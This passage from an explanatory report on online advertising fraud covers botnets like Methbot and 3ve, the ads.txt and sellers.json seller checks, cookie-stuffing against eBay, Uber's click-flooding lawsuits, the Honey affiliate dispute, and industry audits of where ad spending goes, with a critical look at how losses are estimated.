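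The malware was hard to study because it checked for security software before it ran and carried out ad fraud only in certain places. When the investigators first tried their samples, nothing happened, and they worked out why with two security firms, Proofpoint and Malwarebytes. They then watched the operation for months without alerting its operators, who could have quickly replaced any blocked addresses. Google and White Ops say they protected their own customers during this period, but advertisers who relied on other companies may have kept paying. When the partners acted together in 2018, the botnet's bid requests fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

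In November 2018, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges over both operations in *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. According to the indictment, Methbot cost businesses more than $7 million, and the part of 3ve that used infected computers cost them more than $29 million. Police had arrested three of the eight defendants, in Malaysia, Bulgaria and Estonia.

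In May 2021, a jury found Zhukov guilty of wire fraud, money laundering and two conspiracy charges, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. The evidence included a conversation in which he called himself the "king of fraud". The judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3.8 million. He lost his appeal in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *Russian National Behind ‘Methbot’ Loses Bid to Undo Conviction* (2023).

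Sergey Ovsyannikov and Yevgeniy Timchenko pleaded guilty in the 3ve case. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Timchenko worked for Ovsyannikov and handled logistics, including setting up the servers that controlled the infected computers. The United States later recovered $15.1 million from Swiss accounts. A third defendant, Aleksandr Isaev, was still at large when the department announced the recovery.

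An advertiser could not have discovered any of this with a holdout test alone. Bots don't buy products, so a test would have shown no effect, but it would also have shown no effect if real people had ignored the ads. It took server records and malware samples to establish that the viewers were fake, and the trial established who had faked them and why.

### Checking who is allowed to sell

Both operations depended on domain spoofing, in which a seller enters a well-known publisher's address in a bid request for ad space somewhere else. For a long time, bidders had no list to check that address against.

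In September 2017, the *Financial Times* said it had found counterfeit versions of its ad space. Display space was on offer on ten exchanges and video space on 15, although the newspaper did not sell video ads through exchanges. It estimated that the counterfeit space was worth about £1 million a month. The newspaper could recognise the fakes because, unlike advertisers, it knew which companies it had authorised to sell its space.

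The Interactive Advertising Bureau's technical body, IAB Tech Lab, had introduced a standard called ads.txt a few months earlier to make that knowledge public. It works as follows:

1. A publisher puts a text file on its own website. The file names each exchange that may sell its space, with the seller's account number there.
2. Each entry is marked "direct" if the publisher controls the account, or "reseller" if another company does.
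3. A DSP regularly collects these files from many websites.
4. When a bid request arrives, the DSP looks up the page's domain and compares the seller's account with the list.
5. If the account is missing, the DSP ignores the request.

A fraudster can still give the newspaper's address as its own, but can't add an account to the newspaper's list of sellers without access to its website. By November 2018, more than 500,000 domains had published a list. Google and White Ops checked 3ve's bid requests from early 2018 and found that 80.3% came from sellers missing from the relevant list. If every buyer had enforced the lists, those requests would have earned nothing.

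The other 19.7% passed the check, including 11% from authorised resellers. A publisher that lists dozens of resellers has to trust all of them, since any one could mix counterfeit space with genuine space. The 80.3% also measures 3ve's activity before most buyers enforced the lists. Its operators would presumably have changed their methods if enforcement had cut off that money.

In 2019, IAB Tech Lab added a second file, sellers.json, which exchanges publish. It matches each account number with a company name and shows whether that company owns the ad space or resells it. A related field in the bid request lists every company that handles the sale. Buyers can use both to trace a sale to the company that receives the money, and to refuse long chains or unknown sellers. But an exchange may keep a seller's name confidential.

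Neither file tests whether a person saw the ad. *Google tackles new ad fraud scheme* (Bjorke, 2018) describes a scheme that BuzzFeed News brought to Google's attention. The fraudsters created their own websites and sent a botnet to them, so they did not need to impersonate anyone. Their ads.txt files listed hundreds of their own accounts at 88 exchanges. Every sale through those accounts would have passed the check, because the site's owner had authorised it.

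### From web pages to apps and televisions

Most of the money in the scheme that BuzzFeed News uncovered came from mobile apps. The apps showed ads to some real users and added hidden ads and artificial traffic. This mixture is harder to detect than a site visited only by bots. Google estimated that its advertisers had spent less than $10 million on the apps and websites involved.

IAB Tech Lab extended its seller lists to apps in 2019, but fraudsters were already starting to imitate internet-connected televisions. Television ads are expensive, and one common way of delivering them made fraud easier to hide. A server often inserts the ad into a programme before sending it to the viewer, so ad requests normally come from a data centre, which would be a warning sign on the web. In 2020, White Ops reported an operation named Icebucket that exploited this by inventing viewers. At its peak in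 January of that year, Icebucket accounted for 28% of the connected-TV ad requests that White Ops could see, though that share may not represent the whole market.

More recent operations use real devices in real homes. In July 2025, Google sued the unnamed operators of Badbox 2.0, a botnet of more than 10 million devices, many of them cheap television boxes running an uncertified version of Android. Some were infected before their owners opened the packaging. The botnet loaded hidden ads, among other crimes. Because its requests came from real homes, they looked to ad exchanges like ordinary household traffic.

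HUMAN, as White Ops now calls itself, described another scheme, SlopAds, in September 2025. It involved 224 Android apps with more than 38 million downloads, and at its peak it produced 2.3 billion bid requests a day. The apps checked how each person had found them. They behaved normally for people who had come across them in the app store, as a reviewer might, and loaded hidden ads only for those who had installed them after clicking on one of the fraudsters' own ads. Google removed the apps. (Other companies have claimed the credit for real app installs, which has led to lawsuits instead of takedowns.)

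MediaPost's *AI Driving Rising Levels Of Manipulative Ad Fraud* (2026) reports that mobile ad fraud has "exploded" and that advertising executives want Apple, Google, Microsoft and other app store owners to do more about it.

### Fake leads and what a bidder learns from them

Many advertisers, such as insurers and roofing companies, can't record a sale online. They want leads, which are contact details from people who might buy something later, and any sale happens weeks afterwards on the phone. Their software therefore usually counts a completed form as the conversion, even though a bot can fill one in.

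Suppose a roofing company values each lead at $50 and its automated bidder buys clicks from two sites. On one site, bots click the ads and fill in forms.

| | Honest site | Site with bots |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Real leads | 20 | 5 |
| Fake leads | 0 | 45 |
| Recorded conversion rate | 2% | 5% |
| Bid per click | $1.00 | $2.50 |
| Cost per recorded lead | $50 | $50 |
| Cost per real lead | $50 | $500 |

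If the company pays what it bids, the campaign meets its target exactly on both sites. The bidder offers two and a half times as much for clicks from the site with bots, so it wins more of them and gets more fake leads, which make the higher bids look justified. Smart pricing was supposed to lower the price of fraudulent traffic, but fake conversions cause it to raise the price.

This differs from ordinary click fraud because the damage continues after the fraudster has been paid. A refund returns the money, but the bidder keeps bidding more for the site's traffic unless the platform also removes the fake leads from its training data. If the bots use similar phones or arrive at similar hours, the bidder may also raise its bids for all traffic with those features.

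The company can protect itself by sending the bidder data on which leads became customers. Say a fifth of real leads buy a roof, and each sale earns $250 in profit. The site without bots then brings four sales per 1,000 clicks, so the bid there stays at $1.00. The site with bots brings one, so the bid there falls to 25 cents. But the bidder now learns from five delayed sales instead of 70 immediate leads, so its predictions will be noisier.

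Platforms also try to filter out fake leads. Sharma (2026), in *We're introducing a new transparency tool for invalid traffic in Google Ads*, announced on 12 November that advertisers can now see how much Google's filters saved them and how much Google credited to them afterwards. This is some progress, since Dave and colleagues found in 2012 that ad networks did not even show advertisers which clicks they had been charged for. But the report covers only the invalid traffic that Google caught, and advertisers also want to know about the traffic it missed.

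Sharma, a Google vice president, also writes that the company has reduced advertisers' exposure to invalid leads by an average of 30% so far in 2026. The announcement doesn't explain how Google counted those leads, or what it means by exposure. Even an honest count would be hard to interpret, because Google can count only the fake leads it recognises. If an advertiser used to get 100 fake leads a month and Google recognised 50 of them, a drop to 35 recognised leads could be reported as a 30% reduction. But if bots have improved and Google now misses 65, the advertiser still gets 100 fake leads. A convincing test would compare Google's count with what the advertisers' sales staff found when they contacted the leads.

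### Why estimates of the losses differ so much

Estimates of the money lost to ad fraud range from millions to tens of billions of dollars.

| What the estimate covers | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, 2013 | $100,000 a day | Extrapolation from 54 accounts |
| Methbot, 2016 | $2.6–5.2 million a day | Number of views it could fake, times an assumed price |
| Methbot, September 2014 to December 2016 | Over $7 million in total | Evidence at trial |
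| Part of 3ve, December 2015 to October 2018 | Over $29 million in total | Indictment |
| All ad fraud, 2016 | $7.2 billion a year | Industry estimate |
| Click fraud, 2019 | $42 billion a year | Juniper Research, a market research firm |

Methbot is the best case for comparing methods, because a security company, White Ops, and a court examined the same operation. Krebs on Security (2016), a news site, explains that White Ops multiplied the number of fake video views Methbot could produce each day by an average price of $13 per thousand, which gives $2.6 million a day at 200 million views. AdExchanger's *White Ops Blows The Lid Off A $1 Billion-Plus Russian Botnet* extrapolated the daily figure to more than $1 billion a year. Yet the total that prosecutors proved for more than two years equals less than three days of earnings at White Ops' lowest daily estimate.

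Prosecutors may have missed some payments, and they did not need to find every dollar to win a conviction. But their figure fits what they found in Zhukov's accounts. He kept 75% of the proceeds and made more than $4.8 million, which implies proceeds of about $6.4 million. Methbot much more likely sold only a small part of what it could have produced, or sold it for far less than $13.

Counting bid requests exaggerates losses in the same way. At its peak, 3ve made at least 3 billion bid requests a day. If advertisers had bought them all at $13 per thousand, they would have paid $39 million in a single day, more than the indictment attributes to the charged part of 3ve over almost three years. Google and White Ops caution that more requests did not necessarily mean higher charges to advertisers. Losses from newer schemes are therefore hard to estimate when reports give only bid requests or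 downloads, as the one on SlopAds does.

Estimates for the whole industry have to start from an assumed rate of fraud, and some of these rates are old. Haddadi wrote in 2010 that most experts thought 10% to 15% of pay-per-click traffic was fake, citing a 2006 *BusinessWeek* article. *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild* (2021), a study of Android apps that also repeats Juniper's $42 billion figure, gives the same range. Fraudsters and filters both changed greatly in those 15 years, so the rate is very unlikely to have stayed the same. Applying a constant rate to a growing market also makes estimated losses reach a new record every year.

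Detection errors can also inflate the measured rate. Say 2% of visits to a site come from bots, and a detector flags 90% of those visits but also wrongly flags 3% of human visits. Out of 100,000 visits, it flags 1,800 from bots and 2,940 from people. The reported rate of invalid traffic will be 4.7%, more than double the true rate. This is hard to correct because doing so requires knowing which visits were really fake.

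Companies that sell fraud detection benefit when fraud looks widespread, and ad networks benefit when it looks rare. Dave and colleagues observed that networks tend to underestimate invalid clicks because they can't count the ones they miss, while the networks accuse outside firms of overestimating them. The outside firms did not publish their methods, so nobody could settle the dispute. White Ops' findings about how Methbot worked held up in court, but its estimate of the money involved was far too high. A vendor's technical evidence may deserve more trust than its dollar figures.

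To decide whether to pay for protection, an advertiser needs to know the rate of fake visits in its own traffic, not across the industry. It could estimate that rate with control ads and an extra page, as Dave and colleagues did. In their tests, the estimate stabilized after about 25 engaged visitors, which a large advertiser might get in a day and a small one in several months.

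## Lawsuits over false credit for sales

A company can collect a commission on an online purchase it had nothing to do with. Bot filters don't prevent this, because the customer is real. Berman's model of free-riding predicts that publishers will compete for such credit within the rules, but fraudsters fake the click that entitles them to it.

Most of what outsiders know about this kind of fraud comes from lawsuits. Court files contain contracts and internal messages that researchers rarely see, but a complaint is one side's account, and many cases settle before anybody tests it. Goldman (2008), in *eBay Cracks Down on Cookie Stuffing*, called it "exceedingly rare" for companies to sue the partners who cheat them. Companies normally cancel unpaid commissions and write off those already paid, so the disputes that reach court tend to be very large.

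### eBay's two best-paid affiliates

An affiliate is a website or person that earns a commission by sending customers to a shop. Many advertisers thought this was safe because they paid only after a sale.

When someone clicked on an eBay ad on an affiliate's site, eBay placed a cookie with the affiliate's ID in that person's browser. If the person later registered or bought something, eBay paid the affiliate. When a browser held cookies from several affiliates, the affiliate with the most recent cookie got all the credit, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss Etc* (2009). Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, report that eBay paid up to $35 for a new user and up to 75% of its own revenue from anything a referred user bought within seven days.

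In cookie-stuffing, an affiliate puts its cookie in people's browsers without their clicking on anything. Shawn Hogan changed the code of the advertising network he ran so that when someone viewed a page in the network, their browser silently requested eBay's home page and received his cookie. Brian Dunning gave away small tools for websites, including one that showed MySpace users where their visitors were. Every page with one of these tools placed his company's cookie on its visitors' computers.

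Suppose an affiliate stuffs cookies into a million browsers, and 2% of those people were going to buy something on eBay that week anyway. If eBay earns $4 on each purchase, the affiliate collects $3 on each of 20,000 sales, or $60,000, without advertising anything. The trick works best against large shops, because a random person is much more likely to buy from eBay than from a small shoe shop. It can also cheat honest affiliates, since the affiliate who stuffed the cookie gets the credit instead of anyone whose cookie was there earlier.

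Hogan and Dunning became eBay's two highest-paid affiliates. Edelman's *Affiliate Fraud Litigation Index* reports that the indictments put their payments at more than $15.5 million for Hogan and $5.3 million for Dunning between January 2006 and June 2007. Other companies also mistook cookie-stuffers for top performers. The affiliate network LinkShare gave awards to its fastest-growing affiliates and had to revoke three in a row because the winners were stuffing cookies.

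According to the indictments, both men tried to avoid detection by placing no cookies on computers near the offices of eBay or of Commission Junction, which ran the affiliate programme. Hogan told the FBI that he stuffed only one cookie per internet address, so an investigator who repeated a test would see nothing the second time. eBay had been working with the FBI since June 2006 and wrote a program called "Trip Wire" to monitor Hogan's traffic, according to Time's *eBay's $35 Million Mess*. By mid-2007 it had uncovered the scheme.

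Commission Junction's contract made it responsible for detecting fraud, but its internal correspondence shows that it learned of the problem from eBay. It also had a financial reason not to look hard for fraud. Its public price list once listed a fee of $30 for every $100 of commissions. At that rate, Hogan's commissions would have earned it about $4.7 million, though a client as large as eBay may have paid less. eBay later ended its seven-year relationship with the company.

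Hogan pleaded guilty in December 2012, and a judge sentenced him to five months in prison, three years of supervised release and a $25,000 fine. Dunning pleaded guilty to wire fraud in April 2013 and received 15 months.

The pleas establish that the fraud took place, but not how much it cost eBay. *Laguna Niguel Man Receives Fifteen-Month Prison Term For Defrauding eBay* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California) reports that Dunning's company earned about $5.2 million in commissions. For sentencing, however, he and the prosecutors agreed that only $200,000 to $400,000 of this, or 4% to 8%, came from the scheme. That range was negotiated and may be too low. But it casts doubt on the usual description of the whole $21 million as eBay's loss, because both men could also have earned commissions on real clicks.

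Both men also blamed eBay. Hogan wrote in 2010 that eBay's staff had told him the programme's terms were "a bit of a facade" and had advised him how to avoid being flagged. He said he had given one employee $50,000 for a car. Dunning blames the way eBay ran the programme and communicated with its affiliates, but concedes that he ignored "many red flags". No trial tested these claims, because both pleaded guilty.

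### Who catches dishonest affiliates

Edelman and Brandi studied whether a merchant does better to police its affiliates itself or to hire someone else to do it. In February and March 2012, they examined 4,523 merchants on the three largest American affiliate networks. Their software simulated people browsing the web on virtual computers, loaded more than two million pages, and found 4,815 affiliates breaking the rules or exploiting gaps in them.

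Edelman and Brandi looked for four practices. Almost everyone in the trade regards cookie-stuffing and adware as violations. Adware watches people visit a shop and then redirects them through an affiliate's link. Edelman and Brandi consider the other two practices, typosquatting and loyalty software, harmful to merchants, but some affiliate managers accept them. Typosquatters register misspelled versions of a shop's address and collect a commission on customers who mistype it. Loyalty software offers rebates or points and automatically claims credit when its user goes to a shop.

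| Who manages the affiliates | What they can see | Usual pay | Difference from in-house staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house staff | What the network chooses to share | Mostly salary | |
| Outside agency | Affiliates' behaviour towards several clients | Flat fee or a share of spending | 44% less cookie-stuffing |
| Affiliate network | Records from all its merchants | A share of commissions | 31% less adware, 40% more typosquatting |

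The percentages follow from the coefficients in Edelman and Brandi's 2014 draft of the study, assuming their statistical model takes the usual logarithmic form. The table leaves out differences that could easily be due to chance.

Edelman and Brandi's explanation is that whoever manages an affiliate program needs information to catch clear violations and the right incentives to reject disputed practices. A network can see that the same affiliate produces suspicious clicks at dozens of shops. But if it charges 20% of commissions for management and 30% for tracking, it earns 50 cents from every additional dollar its client pays to a typosquatter. An agency that charges 20% for management earns 20 cents, and an employee on a fixed salary earns nothing extra. Networks are stricter about cookie-stuffing and adware because a client who discovers an obvious fraud may leave, as eBay did.

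The evidence is better for the second half of this explanation than for the first. Merchants that had a network manage their affiliates had significantly more of the two disputed practices, whichever other factors the researchers controlled for. They had fewer clear violations, but this difference was not statistically significant with all the controls. Outside agencies did at least as well as in-house staff on every measure. The size of their advantage in limiting cookie-stuffing is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 67%, because the software found only 267 cases.

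The merchants also chose their own managers, so other differences between the merchants may explain some of the results. Edelman and Brandi could not identify the manager for 38% of merchants, and they estimate that their software found at most a tenth of the fraud. The data are from 2012, and affiliates' methods have changed since, but networks whose income depends on commissions still have a reason to tolerate questionable affiliates.

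### What happened when Uber stopped its ads

A company advertising its app usually pays for installs that follow a click on its ad. Uber bought such ads through Fetch, a London agency, and paid it $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017, according to Parker's *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'*.

Early in 2017 the activist group Sleeping Giants complained that Uber's ads were appearing on Breitbart, a far-right news site. Uber blocked the site, but the ads kept appearing there. Uber then paused 10% of its ad spending, expecting to lose many new users. *How Uber's Ad Fraud Lawsuit Highlights a Billion-Dollar Brand Problem* (Rowe, 2021) reports that the pause made so little difference that Uber cut more, and eventually decided it did not need $100 million of its $150 million ad budget.

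According to Uber's complaint in a later lawsuit, the total number of installs hardly changed when the company suspended its campaign in March 2017. Installs credited to ads fell, and "organic" installs, which aren't credited to any ad, rose by almost the same number. Uber concluded that the ad networks had been claiming credit for people who were going to install the app anyway.

The rise in organic installs follows automatically from the first piece of evidence, so it adds no further support. Every install is either credited to an ad or organic, so if ad-credited installs fall and the total stays the same, organic installs have to rise. Judging the ads' effect requires knowing whether the total would also have stayed the same with the ads running.

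Unlike eBay in its regional search experiment, Uber did not randomly choose where or when to stop its ads, so other changes in demand could have affected total installs. Suppose Uber gets 100,000 installs a week and credits 60,000 of them to ads, at $10 each. It stops the ads and gets 98,000 installs the following week.

| Installs that week if the ads had continued | Installs the ads would have caused | Cost of each |
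|---|---|---|
| 98,000 | None | No return at all |
| 100,000 | 2,000 | $300 |
| 105,000 | 7,000 | $86 |

The company can't tell from the shutdown which row is right, so if a new customer is worth $100, it can't tell whether the ads were profitable. But it can reject the networks' claim to have caused 60,000 installs. For that to be true, installs from people who saw no ads would have had to jump from 40,000 to 98,000 in the same week the ads stopped. A shutdown without randomisation can expose a very large overstatement, even though it can't measure a small effect.

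It also can't prove fraud. Most of the sales credited to eBay's search ads would have happened without them, even though the ads were genuine. Uber's lawyers needed other evidence to show that somebody had faked the clicks on its ads.

### Clicks from nearly everyone with a flashlight app

In June 2019 Uber sued five ad networks that had received $70 million through Fetch. AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* lists some of the figures in the complaint. One network, YouAppi, reported 55,430 clicks a day on Uber's ads in a flashlight app that had 54,735 daily users. Even if people clicked on 2% of the ads they saw, the average user would have had to see about 50 Uber ads a day.

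Two of the networks, Hydrane and BidMotion, said they had bought most of their ad space from exchanges such as Twitter's MoPub, but MoPub told Uber that it was unaware of any such purchases. Most of the reported clicks also lacked a device ID, which made it harder to check whether the click and the installation came from the same phone.

Uber sought up to $17 million in a separate case against the ad company Phunware. Uber's law firm, Reed Smith (2021), says most of the installs Phunware claimed came from click flooding, in which a fraudster reports huge numbers of clicks that phone owners never made. Some of those owners install the app soon afterwards for their own reasons, and the fraudster gets the credit. Cookie-stuffing works in much the same way.

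The timing of clicks can reveal flooding. A person who clicks on an ad for an app and wants it will usually install it within minutes. Fake clicks have no connection with the decision to install, so the delays between click and install are spread over hours or days. An advertiser that looks only at its cost per install won't notice, because that cost can look normal. An Uber employee did raise serious concerns about Phunware in 2016, about a year before the Breitbart complaints.

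Uber first sued Fetch in September 2017. Fetch's founder, James Connelly, called the allegations "completely without merit" and said Uber wanted to avoid paying its suppliers, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Sues Fetch Media For Fraudulent Ads*. The Independent reported that Uber withdrew the suit on 22 December and said it would pursue related claims in a state court. The following month, Fetch sued Uber over millions of dollars in unpaid bills. Fetch called Uber a "faithless business partner" and said it had helped monitor fraud even though its contract didn't require this, according to PYMNTS.

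The suit against the five networks settled in May 2021, so no court ruled on whether the flashlight clicks were fake. Reed Smith describes the Phunware case as a multimillion-dollar win, but the firm represented the winning side. None of these cases confirms the famous $100 million figure, because the sums in dispute were smaller and covered more than two years. Uber's decision that it did not need the ads also does not show that all of them were fraudulent.

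The five networks had bought much of their traffic from smaller companies that Uber could not identify and listed in its complaint as 100 unnamed defendants. Augustine Fou, an independent fraud researcher, told AdExchanger that suing them was futile for that reason. He also put some of the blame on advertisers that keep demanding more installs than real people can supply.

### Whether Honey took other people's commissions

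Honey is a free browser extension that looks for discount codes at checkout. PayPal bought it for $4 billion in 2020. Since December 2024, YouTubers and other online creators have been suing PayPal, alleging that Honey takes their affiliate commissions just before the purchase.

Say a viewer watches a review of a laptop, clicks on the reviewer's link to Dell and puts the laptop in the cart. Honey's pop-up appears at checkout. According to the creators, if the viewer responds to it in any way, Honey opens a hidden tab for a couple of seconds, which replaces the reviewer's affiliate ID with PayPal's. They say this happened at least until December 2024, even if Honey found no discount or the viewer just closed the pop-up. Under last-click attribution, PayPal, not the reviewer, then gets the whole commission.

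Who loses depends on why the shopper was there. On a $100 purchase with a 5% commission, there are three main possibilities:

| Shopper | Commission without Honey | Commission with Honey | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came through a reviewer's link | $5 to the reviewer | $5 to PayPal | The reviewer |
| Typed the shop's address and had decided to buy | None | $5 to PayPal | The shop |
| Would have left without Honey's discount | None, because there is no sale | $5 to PayPal | Nobody |

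PayPal emphasises the third kind of shopper, arguing that many purchases would not have happened without Honey's discounts and rewards. It also says that users gave Honey broad permissions when they installed it, that the creators are treating ordinary competition as computer fraud, and that any loss comes from last-click attribution, which PayPal does not control.

The last argument succeeded at first. On 21 November 2025, Judge Beth Labson Freeman dismissed the suit because the creators had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions, as Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025) reported. In January 2026, the creators filed a new complaint that quoted the contracts. Dell, for example, agrees to pay the affiliate who provided "the last link to the Dell Site that a visitor uses" before buying. This wording helps the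 creators, because a shopper doesn't knowingly use a link in a hidden tab.

They also added an experiment. An expert clicked on the Dell link of one of the creators, Justin Tech Tips, and bought something without using Honey, and the creator received a commission. The expert then repeated the purchase but interacted with Honey at checkout, and the creator received nothing. Because software that follows fixed instructions should do the same thing each time, two purchases are more informative here than in a test of an ad's effect on shoppers, where they would be far too few.

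On 22 June 2026, Freeman let all seven of the creators' claims proceed (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, 2026). At this stage a judge has to assume the allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish that PayPal did anything wrong. Freeman accepted that some purchases might not have happened without Honey, but said this would affect the amount of damages rather than whether the creators could sue.

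Courts have disagreed about similar extensions. In 2025 a federal court in Virginia let creators sue Capital One over its shopping extension. In March 2026 a court in New York dismissed computer fraud claims against RetailMeNot. Shoppers had to actively use RetailMeNot's extension before it replaced anyone's ID, and the judge regarded this as permission. Freeman said the Honey case was different because Honey's users allegedly triggered the replacement just by closing a pop-up.

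Honey's users have sued separately, mainly over its promise to find the best discounts. A judge permanently dismissed a suit by British users in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Honey Browser Extension Defeats Consumer Discount Deception Suit* (2026). The same judge had refused in March to send another consumer case to private arbitration, according to Daily Journal's *Attorney prevails against PayPal in first oral argument over browser* (2026).

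The creators' test purchases show who received the commission but not who caused the sale, because the expert was going to buy from Dell both times. Many people who watch a laptop review have also already chosen the laptop, and the reviewer still earns a commission when they buy it. The creators' claim rests on their contracts, which award the commission for the last link, whether or not it caused the sale. A court can therefore decide that Honey broke the attribution rule without deciding whether the rule gives the commission to the right person.

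The industry's remedies have the same limit. Many affiliate contracts include a "stand-down" rule, which forbids an extension from seeking a click when another affiliate's ID is already present. The creators allege that Honey obeyed such rules mainly when it detected that somebody was testing it. In March 2025 Google changed its rules so that Chrome extensions may add an affiliate code only after the user takes an action and only in return for a real benefit, such as a discount. An extension that follows all these rules can still offer a small discount to a customer who came directly to the shop and was about to pay full price, and the shop then loses both the discount and the commission.

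## Audits of where the money went and of the companies that check

Uber's dispute with its ad networks began when the company found its ads on a site it had blocked. Other large advertisers discovered similar problems around the same time, and some learned that their ads were running on hundreds of thousands of websites. A few cut sites or budgets and watched what happened. Trade bodies then tried to trace ad spending from the advertiser through the auction to the page.

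### What Chase and Procter & Gamble saw

In early 2017 the bank JPMorgan Chase had ads on about 400,000 websites a month. According to The New York Times, only about 12,000 of them had led to any activity beyond an impression, such as a click. The bank checked those sites by hand and kept about 5,000. The *Programmatic Media Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2023), by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, reports that the bank's performance metrics did not get worse after the cut and that it paid about the same per impression.

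A long list of sites may carry very few ads, so we cannot conclude that almost 99% of the sites were worthless. When General Motors examined its campaigns in 2018, it found ads on more than 800,000 sites and apps, but 28,000 of them accounted for 99% of the impressions. Even if ads on the remaining 772,000 had worked twice as well as the others, the company would have lost only about 1% of the sales its ads produced by moving them elsewhere, which is too little to notice. It also tried shorter lists of 15,000 and 4,000 approved sites and saw no harm to its metrics.

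Chase's experience therefore suggests that an advertiser can safely drop most of the sites that show its ads, but not that Chase had been wasting most of its ad spending. The bank had no randomly chosen comparison group, and its metrics were proxies.

Procter & Gamble, which makes Tide and Pampers, cut its digital advertising by more than $100 million from April to June 2017, and its finance chief said that growth had not suffered. The company's sales that quarter were about $16 billion. If the cancelled ads would have brought in $2 of sales per dollar spent, enough to break even at a 50% margin, the company would have lost $200 million in sales, or 1.2% of the total. Growth can easily change by that much for other reasons. Ads for detergent may also work slowly, by keeping a brand familiar for years. Like Uber's shutdown, the cut is evidence only against a very large short-run effect.

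### Following a dollar through the auction

In 2020 the British advertisers' association ISBA and the accounting firm PwC published an audit of 15 advertisers and 12 publishers. PwC tried to match the record of what an advertiser paid for each impression with the record of what the publisher received. It succeeded for only 31 million of 267 million impressions, or 12%. For those impressions, publishers received 51% of the advertisers' money, and agencies and technology companies took about a third in fees PwC could identify. Nobody could explain the remaining 15%. Some of it may have been hidden fees, but mismatched records could also produce the gap.

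ANA's American study, which began with a call for bids in April 2021, examined the quality of impressions as well as fees. This required log-level data, the records of each bid or impression. Sixty-seven advertisers wanted to take part, but only 44 completed the legal work and only 21 got their data. The Trade Desk, Amazon and Yahoo, three of the largest DSPs, did not participate. Google's DSP did not actively participate either, but its customers could hand over their own logs. Kroll, an investigations firm that conducted interviews for the study, found that many buyers "did not even know what log files were".

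The 21 advertisers had spent $123 million on 35.5 billion impressions between September 2022 and January 2023. ANA's technical partner matched the DSPs' logs with those of three verification companies, which recorded whether an ad was viewable and whether the visitor looked like a bot. When both sides supplied data, over 99% of the records matched. PwC had matched only 12%, but it had tried to trace a longer chain that ended with the publisher.

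Here is what happened to $1,000 after it entered a DSP:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fees and data charges at the DSP | $160 |
| Fees at the supply-side platform | $130 |
| Sellers' revenue | $710 |
| Invalid traffic | $5 |
| Ads that were not viewable, could not be measured or ran on made-for-advertising sites | $345 |
| Everything else | $360 |

ANA summarises the last line as 36 cents of each dollar that "effectively reaches the consumer". This is too pessimistic because it excludes ads that people may well have seen but the verification company couldn't measure, for instance because the publisher rejected its tracking code. It also excludes ads on made-for-advertising sites, some of which people certainly saw. ANA calls the value of both kinds of ad subjective. The figure is also too optimistic, since it counts in full an ad that spent one second on the screen of somebody who was going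 to buy anyway.

PwC's 51% for Britain is the share of advertisers' spending that publishers received. The comparable figure in ANA's study is 71%, not 36 cents, though ANA left out agency fees.

The ANA estimated from these results that advertisers could spend $22 billion of the $88 billion open-web market more effectively. That is a large extrapolation from 21 advertisers that volunteered. They had lawyers willing to pursue the data and suppliers willing to release it, so they were probably more careful buyers than most.

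### Why made-for-advertising sites passed the checks

Made-for-advertising sites received 15% of spending and 21% of impressions in the part of the data that ANA could check. Individual advertisers' shares ranged from 0.13% to 42%. ANA identified the sites using a list of 4,500 compiled by the research firm DeepSee, so any such site missing from the list was counted as an ordinary one.

Such a site buys visitors and sells their attention for more than it paid. Suppose it pays 4 cents for a click on a sensational headline at the bottom of a news article. The visitor clicks through a 15-page slideshow with six ads per page, which makes 90 impressions. If the site keeps $1.50 per thousand impressions, it earns 13.5 cents from that visitor. It needs no regular readers, and its articles only have to be interesting enough to get people to the next slide.

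Visitors to these sites are human, so bot filters don't flag them. Ads fill much of the screen, so many of them count as viewable. Videos start automatically with the sound off, which raises the share that play to the end. Impressions also cost about 25% less than on other sites. All this made bidding algorithms more likely to buy them.

The market research firm Jounce Media estimated that an ad on one of these sites was at least 50% less likely than average to get credit for a sale. The example below uses that estimate and ANA's 25% price difference. The other numbers are made up.

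| | News site | Made-for-advertising site |
|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 impressions | $4.00 | $3.00 |
| Share of impressions that are viewable | 70% | 80% |
| Price per 1,000 viewable impressions | $5.71 | $3.75 |
| Credited sales per million impressions | 20 | 10 |
| Cost per credited sale | $200 | $300 |

A bidder looking for the cheapest viewable impressions buys ads on the made-for-advertising site, while one looking for the cheapest credited sales buys them on the news site. The first bidder learns within seconds of each purchase whether the ad was viewable, but the second needs a million impressions to see 20 sales. This helps explain why so many campaigns targeted viewability.

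The ANA's comparison of open auctions with private deals shows the same problem in real data. In a private deal, selected buyers get access to a seller's ad space at an agreed price.

| How the advertiser bought the space | Price per 1,000 impressions | Made-for-advertising share of impressions | Viewable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private deal covering 1 to 10 sites | $6.03 | 0.02% | 67.7% |
| Private deal covering 11 to 500 sites | $8.49 | 1.3% | 75.6% |
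| Private deal covering more than 500 sites | $5.52 | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| Open auction | $2.75 | 26.8% | 78.8% |

Viewability was highest in the open auctions, where made-for-advertising sites were most common, and lowest in the deals that had almost none. ANA calculated the viewability column from a different set of data, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that a buyer could avoid these sites by demanding more viewable ads. Paying more didn't reliably keep ads off them either. Large private deals cost twice as much as the open auction, and a fifth of their impressions still ran on made-for-advertising sites.

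A buyer who visited one of the sites to check might also have found nothing wrong. Jounce found that many of the sites removed the ads when someone typed in the address, and filled the page with ads only when a visitor arrived through a paid link. The SlopAds apps later used a similar trick to deceive app reviewers.

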